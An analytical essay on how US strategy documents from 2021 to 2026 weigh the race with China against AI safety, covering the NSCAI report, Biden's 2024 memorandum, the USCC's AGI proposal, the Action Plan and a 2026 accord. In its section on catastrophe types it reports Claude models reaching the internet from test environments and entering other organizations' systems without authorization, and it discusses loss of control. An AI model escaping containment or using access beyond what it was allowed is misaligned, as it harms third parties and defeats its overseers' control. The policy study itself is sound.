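# How official US strategy documents weigh competition with China against AI safety

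## Who writes these documents and what they weigh

Since 2021, official bodies in the United States have published a series of strategy documents on artificial intelligence (AI). Most start from the worry that China will overtake the United States in the technology and turn its lead into military and economic power. Many also acknowledge that advanced AI could itself do very large harm. These two worries at least sometimes conflict. A company that spends six months testing a model before release gives its competitors six months to catch up, and a government that drops rules to speed up its companies may drop some that were preventing accidents.

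Five cases show how US officials have weighed competition with China against AI safety: the 2021 final report of a commission on AI and national security, President Joe Biden's October 2024 memorandum, a November 2024 proposal from Congress's China commission for a crash program to build human-level AI, the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, and an executive order and a company accord both dated September 29, 2026. They differ greatly in who wrote them and what they require.

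### What force the documents have

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 members, a mix of technologists, business executives, academics and security professionals. The commission could only advise, and in the preface to its *Final Report* the members describe their task as making recommendations to the President and Congress. The act gave them a list of topics that starts with national competitiveness and ways to keep a technological advantage, with risks of military use and ethical concerns further down. The commissioners called the result a strategy for "winning the AI era". They supplied draft laws and draft executive orders, and Congress had already written some of their earlier recommendations into the 2021 defense act.

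Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000 to report every year on what trade and economic ties with China mean for national security. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's AI industry. The commission's mandate doesn't include judging whether AI is safe to build, which probably partly explains the tone of its 2024 proposal. Chairman Cleveland (2024) noted in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* that the commissioners approved the 2024 report unanimously. It made 32 recommendations. Congress is free to ignore all of them and often ignores most. The commissioners didn't work out the details of the AI program. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch".

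Presidential directives are different because agencies have to follow them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, executive orders and presidential memoranda differ more in form than in substance. Either can have the force of law if the President has the authority to issue it. The government must publish executive orders in the Federal Register, its official journal, but must publish memoranda only when the President decides that they have general applicability and legal effect.

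A presidential directive has limited force, and the limits matter more for AI than for most subjects because the companies that build the technology sit outside the executive branch. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden ordered the AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, to pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models (the most capable models of the time) within 180 days. The tests were "subject to private sector cooperation" because he could not order the companies to hand the models over. A President also can't appropriate money, so he has to carry out his orders largely with funds and powers that agencies already have. A commission can't give orders, but it can ask Congress for billions.

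Executive orders generally have no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* explains, but any later President can revoke them. Biden's memorandum carried out an instruction in his October 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked on his first day back in office. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the change as eliminating "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

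Trump required an AI action plan in an executive order of January 2025, and the resulting plan listed 90 steps the administration meant to take. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* classes it as a policy document with no independent legal force, which makes it weaker than an order. Each step takes effect only when a later order, an agency rule or an appropriation puts it into practice.

The accord of September 2026 has the least legal force. Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, committing the companies to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding. A company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps a tougher law later.

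Trump signed an executive order the same day. Unlike the safety accord, it has legal force, but it only governs the words agencies use. They must write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), points out that the new term keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, so the order doesn't change the reach of federal law. (AI developers usually use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a still hypothetical system that outdoes the best human minds at nearly everything.) Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) reported that some agencies were still writing "AI" more than two months after the order.

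### The five cases in order

| Date | Document | Author | Addressee | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | NSCAI final report | 15 commissioners | President and Congress | Advice |
| October 24, 2024 | National Security Memorandum 25 | President Biden | The Vice President and 25 other officials | Binds agencies |
| November 19, 2024 | USCC annual report, with the proposal for an AI program | The USCC's members | Congress | Advice |
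| July 23, 2025 | AI Action Plan | Trump White House | Mainly federal agencies | Statement of intended steps |
| September 29, 2026 | Executive Order 14434 | President Trump | Federal agencies | Binds agencies' wording |
| September 29, 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | President Trump and six companies | The companies themselves | None in law |

The administration changed in January 2025, midway through the table, and later documents shift only partly from caution to speed. In his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump again refused to "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation, but added that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" that agencies need to handle together.

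### Rival dominance and AI catastrophe

These authors fear that losing would lead to rival dominance, in which China holds a decisive economic or military lead through AI. Not every lead is decisive. A Chinese company could have the best model in the world for a few months without China gaining any power that the United States couldn't answer. Official writing tends to move from the smaller setback to the larger one. In the 2024 memorandum, the White House warned of "losing ground to strategic competitors", and then of ceding the country's technological edge, which would harm national security and erode safety and human rights worldwide. The White House did not name China in this warning or estimate how big a gap would do this damage. Kuiken went further when he told Axios that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover" on human-level AI. That seems to assume that whoever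 arrives first keeps the advantage, which is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

An AI catastrophe is very large harm that AI causes, and it can happen in three ways. In misuse, people use AI to do harm, for example to build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. In an accident, a system fails or behaves in a way nobody intended, but people can still correct it or switch it off. For example, a control system might misread its data and black out a region. In loss of control, an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it.

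An accident can come close to a loss of control. Mascellino reported that by September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. People could still shut the models down, so these were accidents, and small ones compared with a catastrophe. But people who worry about loss of control expect to see this sort of accident first.

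The three routes need to be kept separate because officials often write about misuse at length and skip loss of control. Biden's memorandum is more thorough than most. In it, the White House defined AI safety to include "unintended behavior" as well as malicious use and accidents, and wanted tests of whether a model could carry out malicious behavior autonomously. But most of the memorandum's detailed testing orders are about cyberattacks and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

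Part of the reason is surely that misuse resembles the problems security agencies already know. It involves an enemy they can watch and deny tools to. Measures against misuse are also fairly compatible with racing China. A company that guards its model's weights (the trained parameters that make the model work) against theft keeps them from both terrorists and Beijing. Loss of control is harder to reconcile with racing. If developers don't yet know how to make a very capable system reliably do what they intend, the obvious remedy is to wait to build it until they do, which reduces the US lead.

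### Four ways to relate the two aims

These documents and the debate around them contain four positions on how the goals of beating China and avoiding a catastrophe affect each other.

On the simplest view, more safety means a smaller US lead over China, because tests and rules take time and money. People who accept this can still disagree about whether to give up part of the lead or cut the rules. The White House summed up its Action Plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations that hinder America's ability to lead". It thus accepts the tradeoff, at least for the rules it has in mind, and chooses speed.

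Others hold that safety helps win the race, because customers, allies and armed forces adopt systems they can trust. In the 2024 memorandum, the White House called testing infrastructure "essential" to preserving American leadership. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the commercial argument at the signing of the 2026 accord, saying "Safety is how trust is earned." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called this remark the day's credo. The argument clearly has some merit, since a bank won't buy a model that leaks its clients' data, but it covers only the failures that buyers can see and would pay to avoid. It gives a company much less reason to spend on a danger that appears only in far more capable systems, or one that falls mostly on people who aren't its customers.

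Another position treats winning as a safety measure, on the grounds that the world is safer if the United States beats a rival that would be more careless with AI or more hostile. Biden's memorandum has a mild version, in which American leadership lets "like-minded entities" work together against misuse and accidents. This is the most important of the four positions for judging the documents, because it counts all spending on the race as spending on safety. For the argument to hold, American developers must in fact be more careful, the lead must be long enough to use part of it for precautions, somebody must decide to do so, and China must not simply speed up in response. The argument applies much better to misuse than to loss of control, because a system that its own makers can't stop is dangerous whichever country they live in.

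Finally, a document may not mention any conflict between competing with China and AI safety. The first item in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is a program for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. The list contains nothing on AI safety. This omission could mean that the commissioners saw no conflict, or that they thought addressing it was someone else's job.

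A single document can contain more than one of these views. In one section of the memorandum, Biden's White House argued both that safety work preserves the US lead and that the lead makes the world safer. Both claims can be true in general, but officials can't decide from either what to do about a particular model.

### Four questions for each document

Statements of concern are cheap, so a fair comparison has to look past them. Four questions do most of the work.

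1. Which loss do the authors name? Where they name an AI catastrophe, it matters whether they mean misuse, accident or loss of control.

2. What gets money and deadlines? In the 2024 memorandum, the National Security Agency had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether AI models could help with cyberattacks. Several agencies, the same one included, were also to give priority to research on AI safety, but only "as appropriate" and with no date. The first instruction is much easier to check, and much harder to let slide.

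3. What happens when the aims collide? Suppose a test shows that a new American model gives real help to someone making a pathogen, and a Chinese company is three months behind. Under the memorandum, the AI Safety Institute would pass the finding to the developer with any recommendations for reducing the risk. The decision to release would stay with the company.

4. Do the authors propose talks with China? If each country hurries mainly because the other does, an agreement could let both take more care without either falling behind. It would also need some way to catch cheating, and a government that expects to win has less reason to seek one. Biden gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy on international AI governance, and asked that it include "guidance on engaging with competitors".

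## The final report of the National Security Commission on AI, 2021

The NSCAI's final report is the earliest and by far the longest of the five documents. The commissioners approved the 756-page report unanimously and submitted it to Congress and President Biden on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). This was almost two years before ChatGPT's release, when few people outside research had used a large language model. That timing largely explains which dangers the commissioners took seriously.

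### The commissioners and their brief

Congress asked the commission for a study of military risks that covered the laws of war and "escalation dynamics", the ways a small clash can grow into a large war, as The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm* noted. The mandate therefore included military accidents from the start, but it included accidents with civilian AI only if they count among the "ethical concerns" that Congress also listed.

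Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive and chairman of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Several other members held senior jobs at companies that sell AI or computing to the government. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud division. The rest came mostly from research institutes, universities and government. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier worked on extinction risks at Oxford University, so at least one commissioner knew the arguments about catastrophic risks from AI well.

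NSCAI's *The Final Report* has two parts of eight chapters each. Part I, "Defending America in the AI Era", covers foreign threats, the armed forces, intelligence, government hiring, the reliability of AI systems and civil liberties. Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition", covers talent, research funding, patents, chips, export controls and alliances. Nearly all the safety material is in Part I, mostly in chapter 4 on autonomous weapons and chapter 7 on testing. No chapter in Part II is mainly about safety. This layout implies that safety concerns how the government uses AI and is separate from how fast American companies build it.

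### The case for competing, and its price

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's central warning, given in the executive summary, was that China has "the might, talent, and ambition to surpass the United States" in AI and could be the world leader within a decade "if current trends do not change". The commissioners put no probability on this. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work went a little further and called China "an AI peer in many areas" and already ahead in some applications. The evidence for the comparison looks thin in places. In the commission's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021), the footnote to the claim that China was already a peer cites an article that Schmidt had co-written.

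The commissioners also believed that an early lead would grow. They ended the executive summary by asserting that AI advances "confer significant first-mover advantages". The January draft contains a fuller version of the argument, based on online platforms. A company with more users collects more data, trains better algorithms, and so attracts still more users, until only a few companies are left. If those companies are Chinese, Beijing can harvest foreigners' data and gain leverage over their governments. This mechanism is real, and it could turn a commercial lead into dominance by a rival. But it fits shopping apps and social networks much better than it fits weapons or scientific discoveries, and the commissioners applied the conclusion to all of them.

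Their main demands followed from this:

- The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies should be "AI-ready" by 2025. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* describes this partly as troops with basic digital literacy and access to the software and infrastructure they need. To get there, the Pentagon was to build a common digital infrastructure, change how it buys technology, and give up some weapons unsuited to AI-enabled warfare.
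- Congress should double federal spending on non-defense AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Halving backward from there gives $16 billion for 2025, $8 billion for 2024, $4 billion for 2023 and $2 billion for 2022, or $62 billion over the five years.
- The country should stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. A generation is one step in manufacturing technology, and the leading chipmakers have typically taken two or three years over each. Schmidt and Work thought that rebuilding US chip manufacturing would take perhaps $35 billion in federal money.
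- A new Technology Competitiveness Council, led by the Vice President, should run the whole strategy from the White House.

Schmidt and Work gave a figure of $40 billion for federal AI research, which probably included defense research as well, and called it "a modest down payment". They expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow, and compared the effort to the $10 billion that Congress committed to the interstate highways in 1956 (about $96 billion in 2021 money). Work also said "This will be expensive" at the meeting where the commissioners approved the report (Defense One, 2021).

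The commissioners wanted the US to keep a two-generation lead in chips both by moving faster and by slowing China down. Along with the subsidies, they asked for export controls on chipmaking equipment, coordinated with allies. A lead of that size could in principle give the US time to be cautious, but the executive summary doesn't suggest using it that way and gives only military and economic reasons for wanting it.

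### Autonomous weapons

The longest discussion of danger concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* concludes that well-designed and well-tested autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human authorizes their use, and that the Pentagon's existing procedures are good enough to ensure this. It also says there is little evidence that rivals have procedures as strict, and that the United States should not support a global ban.

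Under the commissioners' standard, once a commander has approved a target or a group of targets, the machine may carry out the rest of the attack without a person approving each step. The commander remains accountable. A weapon that spends a long time in a city, where conditions change quickly, may need frequent authorization, while one that operates underwater or in space may need much less. The Pentagon's own rule, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but, like the commissioners' standard, sets no minimum. It also requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before troops receive it.

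The commissioners gave several reasons for rejecting a ban. Governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, so a treaty might be too vague or might cover weapons the United States already has. Nobody could verify compliance either, because a weapon's autonomy depends mostly on its software, and inspectors would need access to the code at short notice, which no military would allow. Russian or Chinese promises "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would in practice restrain only the countries that keep their word. It could also split the United States from any allies that signed.

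The verification argument is the strongest of these. One can count missiles from a satellite, but a drone that needs a human's permission to fire may look the same as one that doesn't. The commissioners asked the Defense and Energy Departments to look for ways to solve this problem, such as weapons that keep tamper-proof records of their operations, which inspectors could spot-check after a suspected violation. They also left open the possibility of limits on particular kinds of weapons once compliance could be verified.

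The commissioners were willing to accept an unverifiable promise on nuclear weapons. They wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorize a nuclear strike, to repeat this in the next Nuclear Posture Review (the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy), and to press Russia and China to do the same. AI could still help with early warning. The pledge would change nothing for the United States, since only the President can order a nuclear strike. The commissioners were less sure about Russia and China. Russia had reportedly once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorization, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that Beijing would make such a pledge.

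The commissioners accepted an unverifiable pledge on nuclear launch systems but rejected one on autonomous weapons. The two positions can be reconciled because the incentives differ, though the commissioners didn't make this argument themselves. They called the nuclear case a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so an unenforced promise is worthless. But they went on to describe what game theorists call an assurance game. A country has less reason to automate its launch system if it trusts that its rivals haven't automated theirs, so reassurance can be enough. Autonomous weapons are closer to a true prisoner's dilemma, because an army that expects them to win battles will want them even if its enemy has none. The commissioners did concede in a footnote that no agreement will remove the incentive to automate nuclear launch for a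 leader who trusts machines more than his own officers.

The commissioners also proposed talks on how AI could escalate a crisis. They wanted to add AI to the agenda of the existing US Strategic Security Dialogue with Russia. The United States had no equivalent dialogue with China, which had resisted the idea for nearly a decade, but in the previous year the commissioners had seen signs that Beijing was interested in formal talks about military AI. Such talks might lead to an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent clashes between their ships. The three countries might also build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems, which would stop the systems from escalating a conflict in certain situations unless a human stepped in.

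These are serious proposals from commissioners who thought China was determined to win. However, the proposals have no budget, and only the nuclear statement has anything like a date. The commissioners wrote a separate action plan for every other chapter, but they put the details for this one in the chapter itself, citing the topic's importance.

Chapter 4 is also in tension with the executive summary. In chapter 4, the commissioners warned that AI-enabled weapons will speed up war and leave less time to calm a crisis. In the executive summary, they gave the same speed as a reason to adopt AI quickly, because unaided human operators "will not be able to keep up" with machine attacks. Both statements are probably true, and together they mean that the recommended defense adds to the danger. The commissioners relied on testing and talks to contain that danger.

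### Justified confidence

Chapter 7, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, covers testing. The commissioners took the phrase "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard, which holds that people need good grounds for depending on a system, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it. The chapter describes the AI of the time as often brittle near the limits of its abilities, and says those limits were hard to predict. It adds that AI was vulnerable to attack and sometimes biased, and that the people working with it might trust it too much or too little.

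The commission concluded that the methods agencies used for older systems couldn't establish whether an AI system would perform as intended, and that the government needed "an entirely new type" of testing. It recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, publish standards and metrics and keep them up to date, and that the Pentagon test systems continuously. It also recommended more federal money for research on security, robustness and interpretability (the study of why a model produces the output it does). It said each important security agency should have a full-time senior official for responsible AI, which only the Defense Department had at the time. It also called for a way for staff to raise concerns about irresponsible development and a special review of the most sensitive systems.

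Most of the chapter is still sound, and much of the later official work on AI testing covers the same topics for different systems. But the chapter is about AI that the government buys and uses. Its checks would not have applied to a company that trained a dangerous model and sold it to the public. The commissioners had little reason to think of that as a national security problem, because in 2021 the danger seemed to come from what a foreign government or terrorist group did with AI.

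The commission justified this testing by arguing that if AI systems often fail or behave unpredictably, leaders won't adopt them, operators won't use them, and Congress won't fund them. This is the view that safety helps to win the race. It is fairly convincing for military equipment, since soldiers do refuse to use gear they don't trust. But like Huang's commercial version, the argument applies only to faults that users can see.

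The commissioners asked "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" when a system is useful but not yet proven, and left the answer to whoever had to use it, case by case. In the January draft they quoted the basketball coach John Wooden, "be quick, but don't hurry", and warned that rushing could cost the public's trust. In the same passage they argued that delay merely moves the risk onto the next generation, which might have to fight a modern enemy with outdated tools. They set no threshold at which a failed test must stop a deployment.

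### More general AI and keeping it aligned

Very little of the 756-page report covers loss of control. A short passage on more general AI, in a background chapter, comes closest, but it does not discuss what might go wrong. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* describes the AI of 2021 as having "narrow and deep competencies" and lacking common sense. In the January draft, the commissioners noted that some researchers were aiming for AGI and that success would have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security. They judged breakthroughs to be "decades away and in no way guaranteed", and added that the United States should not shy away from working toward such systems.

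The commission revised its report between January and March 2021. In the final version, it acknowledged that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could be dangerous and called for research on value alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue goals that match human values. This was probably one of the first times an official US body had asked for such research. The passage doesn't specify a budget, agency or date for it.

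In October 2020 the Future of Life Institute (2020) sent the commissioners a joint comment with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. They agreed that AI might transform national security, and argued that protecting the country would take "broad and sometimes unorthodox thinking". A draft three months later still left alignment out of its AGI passage, so it's unclear whether the comment contributed to the later change.

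The dangers the commissioners considered serious were therefore mostly hostile acts. They wrote at length about Russian and Chinese disinformation, AI-assisted cyberattacks, terrorists' use of cheap drones, and the theft of Americans' personal data. They wanted biosecurity to become "a top-tier priority". They took accidents seriously when weapons were involved, especially if an accident might start a war. The phrase "loss of control" appears in chapter 4, in a recommendation to stop the spread of autonomous weapons, where it seems to refer mainly to weapons falling into the wrong hands.

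The commissioners deserve little blame for this, since GPT-3, the best-known language model of the day, could write fluent paragraphs but do very little on its own. Still, they wrote in the same background chapter that "forecasting the future of AI is difficult", and that five years earlier few people would have predicted such fluent text. That should have made them doubt a forecast of "decades" too. Acting on that doubt would have cost little, since a modest research program on alignment would have been tiny next to $32 billion a year.

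### What critics said in 2021

The report was popular in Washington. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that Work had once led, published *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) the same day, welcoming the report as the start of an overarching national strategy for technology. Critics mostly objected to who had written the report, its description of AI competition as a race, and its position on weapons.

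Some of the commissioners worked for companies that stood to gain from their advice. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, Moore and Horvitz abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest. Chapter 2 covers the Pentagon's digital foundations, and chapter 11 covers the research budget and a national research infrastructure that includes cloud computing, which Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle all sell. At the time, Microsoft and Amazon were fighting in court over a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

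The commissioners pointed to their openness. NSCAI's *Preface* lists five public meetings with about 15 hours of debate, more than 2,500 pages released under freedom of information law, and over 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. That is a good record for a national security body, but it was not entirely voluntary. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, had sued for access, and a federal judge ruled in December 2019 and June 2020 that the commission had to follow the laws on open records and open meetings. Openness and abstentions also address only the narrower conflict, in which a member votes for something his employer sells. The broader worry is that people who build AI for a living will tend to see more AI as the answer. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a later critique, describes the commission as "stacked with industry insiders"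 who wanted a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. The commissioners did aim their testing rules at government agencies rather than AI companies, which fits that suspicion but also fits the simpler explanation that Congress had asked them about defense.

Others rejected the idea of a race. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* argued that the report reinforced the belief among senior officials in both parties that the United States was in a long struggle with China for global supremacy and might lose. In a critique for the AI Now Institute, Lucy Suchman, a scholar of human-computer interaction and military technology, criticized six premises that she thought the commissioners had left unexamined. In *AI and National Security*, Hendrix interviewed her about the critique and the "supposed arms race".

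In a 2019 interim report, the commissioners wrote that they were "not glorifying the prospect of AI-enabled warfare" but had to respond to the choices of strategic competitors (Breaking Defense, 2019). Schmidt and Work added in 2021 that countries should "race together" on problems like vaccines, while insisting that the United States had to win the competition with China. But Chinese planners can make the same argument as the 2019 report, and each side can then treat the other's response as evidence that it must respond too. The commissioners understood this dynamic, and warned in chapter 4 of the final report that competition could push states to field untested systems and leave humans less time to intervene. They then concluded that Pentagon procedures would protect the United States from that pressure, and that Russia and China probably had no such protection. Their conclusion about the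 United States relies heavily on procedures that had never been tested in a close race in AI weapons.

Humanitarian lawyers objected to the commission's refusal to support a ban on autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons Increases* argued that the commissioners could have said more about civilians. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose a specific target, so its unpredictability puts bystanders at risk even if no war escalates. The commissioners replied that AI could save civilians. They cited a study of the war in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the incidents in which US forces caused civilian casualties. Machines may come to recognize targets better than tired soldiers do. This is a good argument for AI that helps soldiers identify targets, but a much weaker one for letting the machine fire, because an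 army can use the better recognition and still leave the decision to fire to a person. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* identified escalation as the one area where the commissioners did worry about rapid weaponization.

### What became of the recommendations

Congress adopted some of the commission's earlier ideas in the 2021 defense act. It set up a task force to plan a national AI research infrastructure and moved the Pentagon's AI center directly under the deputy secretary of defense. It also authorized subsidies for chip factories but did not fund them.

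| Recommendation | Main aim | What had happened by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| About $35 billion for chip manufacturing | Competition | Congress provided $39 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 |
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment, with allies | Competition | The Commerce Department issued broad controls in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own in 2023 |
| $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research by 2026 | Competition | Spending remained at a few billion dollars a year |
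| National AI research infrastructure | Competition | The National Science Foundation launched a pilot in January 2024 |
| Technology Competitiveness Council | Competition | Biden didn't create one |
| Public statement that only humans can authorize nuclear use | Safety | The Pentagon put a commitment to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review |
| Regular talks with China on AI and crises | Safety | The two governments held one formal meeting on AI, in May 2024 |
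| International standards for military AI | Safety | The United States launched a nonbinding declaration in 2023, and more than 50 countries endorsed it |
| Federal standards for testing AI | Safety | The standards institute published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023 |

The commission's safety proposals did about as well as its competition proposals by number adopted, but the competition proposals received far more money and legal force. The chip subsidies pay companies and the export controls bind them, while the safety proposals that succeeded led to statements and voluntary guidance. This is partly because the commissioners had asked for so little on safety. For example, a government can affirm its existing nuclear policy in a paragraph. The proposals that failed were mostly those that needed a lot of new money, a new institution, or a rival's cooperation.

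It is hard to say how much credit the commission deserves. Chip companies and members of Congress were already pushing for subsidies in 2020, and a shortage of chips for cars helped them more than any report could. Some of the commissioners' influence probably came through their work outside the commission. Matheny joined Biden's White House staff in March 2021. When the commission closed that October, Schmidt funded a successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to carry on its work, though he later argued against a crash program to build AGI.

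The government soon went further on chips than the commissioners had wanted. In September 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told a conference hosted by Schmidt's new organization that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible", and that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. The export controls followed three weeks later.

The talks with Russia and China went less well. The United States suspended its strategic dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, less than a year after the commissioners had proposed adding AI to the agenda. With China, the one clear success was an agreement between Xi Jinping and Biden in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Neither leader could verify the other's pledge, but the commissioners had argued that such a pledge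 would be worth having anyway.

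## The national security memorandum of October 2024

The NSCAI had argued that leaders won't adopt AI they can't trust. Biden made that argument government policy on October 24, 2024, when he signed National Security Memorandum 25 and his staff published rules for how security agencies may use AI. The memorandum is the clearest official statement of the view that safety helps a country win. It is nearly 40 pages long, according to the think tank CSIS's guide, *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, and has a classified annex, mainly on threats from adversaries.

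### Executive Order 14110 and the three objectives

Biden had called for the memorandum in section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, his October 2023 order on AI. That order required large AI developers to share safety test results with the government (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024), which made it stronger than the memorandum in one respect. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President some control over industry for national defense. A company could still release a model that did badly on the tests, but it had to report the results.

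The memorandum did not make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding. In the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to do so. An official answered that work with Congress was ongoing and that the memorandum was about the commitments the government could make itself.

In the memorandum, the White House set three objectives for the United States: to lead the world's development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", to use powerful AI in its security agencies with appropriate safeguards, and to keep building international rules for AI. The first objective combines leadership in AI with safety, two aims that are usually set against each other in this debate. Biden included tests of new models under this objective, along with faster visas for AI specialists and quicker permits for data centers and power plants.

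The administration had little money for the memorandum's plans. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Biden's national security adviser, Sullivan (2024), warned that the country might have to add hundreds of gigawatts of clean power or fall behind. He then had to ask Congress to fund the memorandum, in a year when federal spending on non-defense research had dropped significantly.

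### Why trust should speed up adoption

Sullivan worried most that the United States would build the best models and then fail to use them. He told an audience of military officers that even the best team loses if it never gets onto the field. The officials on the press call named China as the rival that might surprise the United States in this way.

His remedy was more safety work, which he admitted was "a little bit counterintuitive". The reasoning is that if an official doesn't know whether a new AI system works or whether the law allows her to use it, the safe choice for her career is to wait. "Uncertainty breeds caution", as Sullivan put it. Tests and clear rules would remove some of the uncertainty, so officials would use new systems sooner and the armed forces would adopt AI faster than their rivals. An official on the press call said the administration had already seen agencies experiment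 less where law and policy were unclear.

This is plausible, but it combines an argument about clarity with one about reliability. Clarity does not require strict rules, since a one-page policy that permitted nearly everything would also tell officials what they were allowed to do. The reliability argument does support careful testing but, like the NSCAI's version, only for faults that users can see.

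Sullivan cited the railroads, where safety standards let trains run faster. It's a good example, but it doesn't obviously support a voluntary scheme, because American railroads were slow to fit air brakes and automatic couplers to their freight cars, and Congress required both in the Safety Appliance Act of 1893.

### Testing new models

The officials on the press call described the memorandum as a formal charter for the AI Safety Institute, which had existed for about a year. The institute was to test at least two unreleased models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. The tests were also to cover two abilities that bear on loss of control: carrying out malicious behavior autonomously and automating the development of further models with dangerous abilities. These tests measure what a model can do. The memorandum left the harder question of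 whether a model would do such things against its developers' wishes to general research on AI safety.

The target of two models was low, since the institute had already signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It had also tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Biden signed the memorandum. The institute and its British counterpart published results for that model in November and for OpenAI's o1 in December. The memorandum also required the institute to report to the President every year on its findings, whether the fixes had worked and whether its testing methods were adequate.

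Other agencies were to run classified tests. The case for classified testing is strongest with nuclear weapons, because a company can't easily check a model's answers about bomb design when the correct answers are secret. The Energy Department was to build the capacity to evaluate a model within 30 days of receiving it. Where appropriate, it would also test versions given extra training, since someone who steals a model or downloads an open-weight one can retrain it.

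| Task | Lead | Days allowed | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review intelligence priorities on foreign threats to US AI | National Security Council staff and the Director of National Intelligence's office | 90 | January 22, 2025 |
| Build classified tests for cyberattack ability | National Security Agency | 120 | February 21, 2025 |
| Seek to build tests for nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department | 120 | February 21, 2025 |
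| Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release | AI Safety Institute | 180 | April 22, 2025 |
| Write a plan for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | 210 | May 22, 2025 |
| Set up a pilot project for those tests | Energy Department | 270 | July 21, 2025 |

Biological and chemical testing came last, and the first deadline was only for a plan. Part of the difficulty was diplomatic, because Biden told the agencies to make sure nobody could mistake the tests for weapons development, which treaties ban. It was still odd for this testing to be the slowest, since the leading AI companies already treated help with biological weapons as one of the main dangers of their models.

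A bigger problem was that every deadline in the table fell during Trump's administration. Biden signed the memorandum 12 days before the presidential election and 88 days before he left office.

### Protecting the developers from spies

Biden also made foreign spying on American AI companies an intelligence priority. Sullivan said the problem would get more money and people, and that agencies would give companies timely warnings of threats to their networks. Intelligence officials had 180 days to list the weak points in the AI supply chain. The committee that screens foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would give a foreigner access to training methods or "critical technical artifacts", which mostly means model weights.

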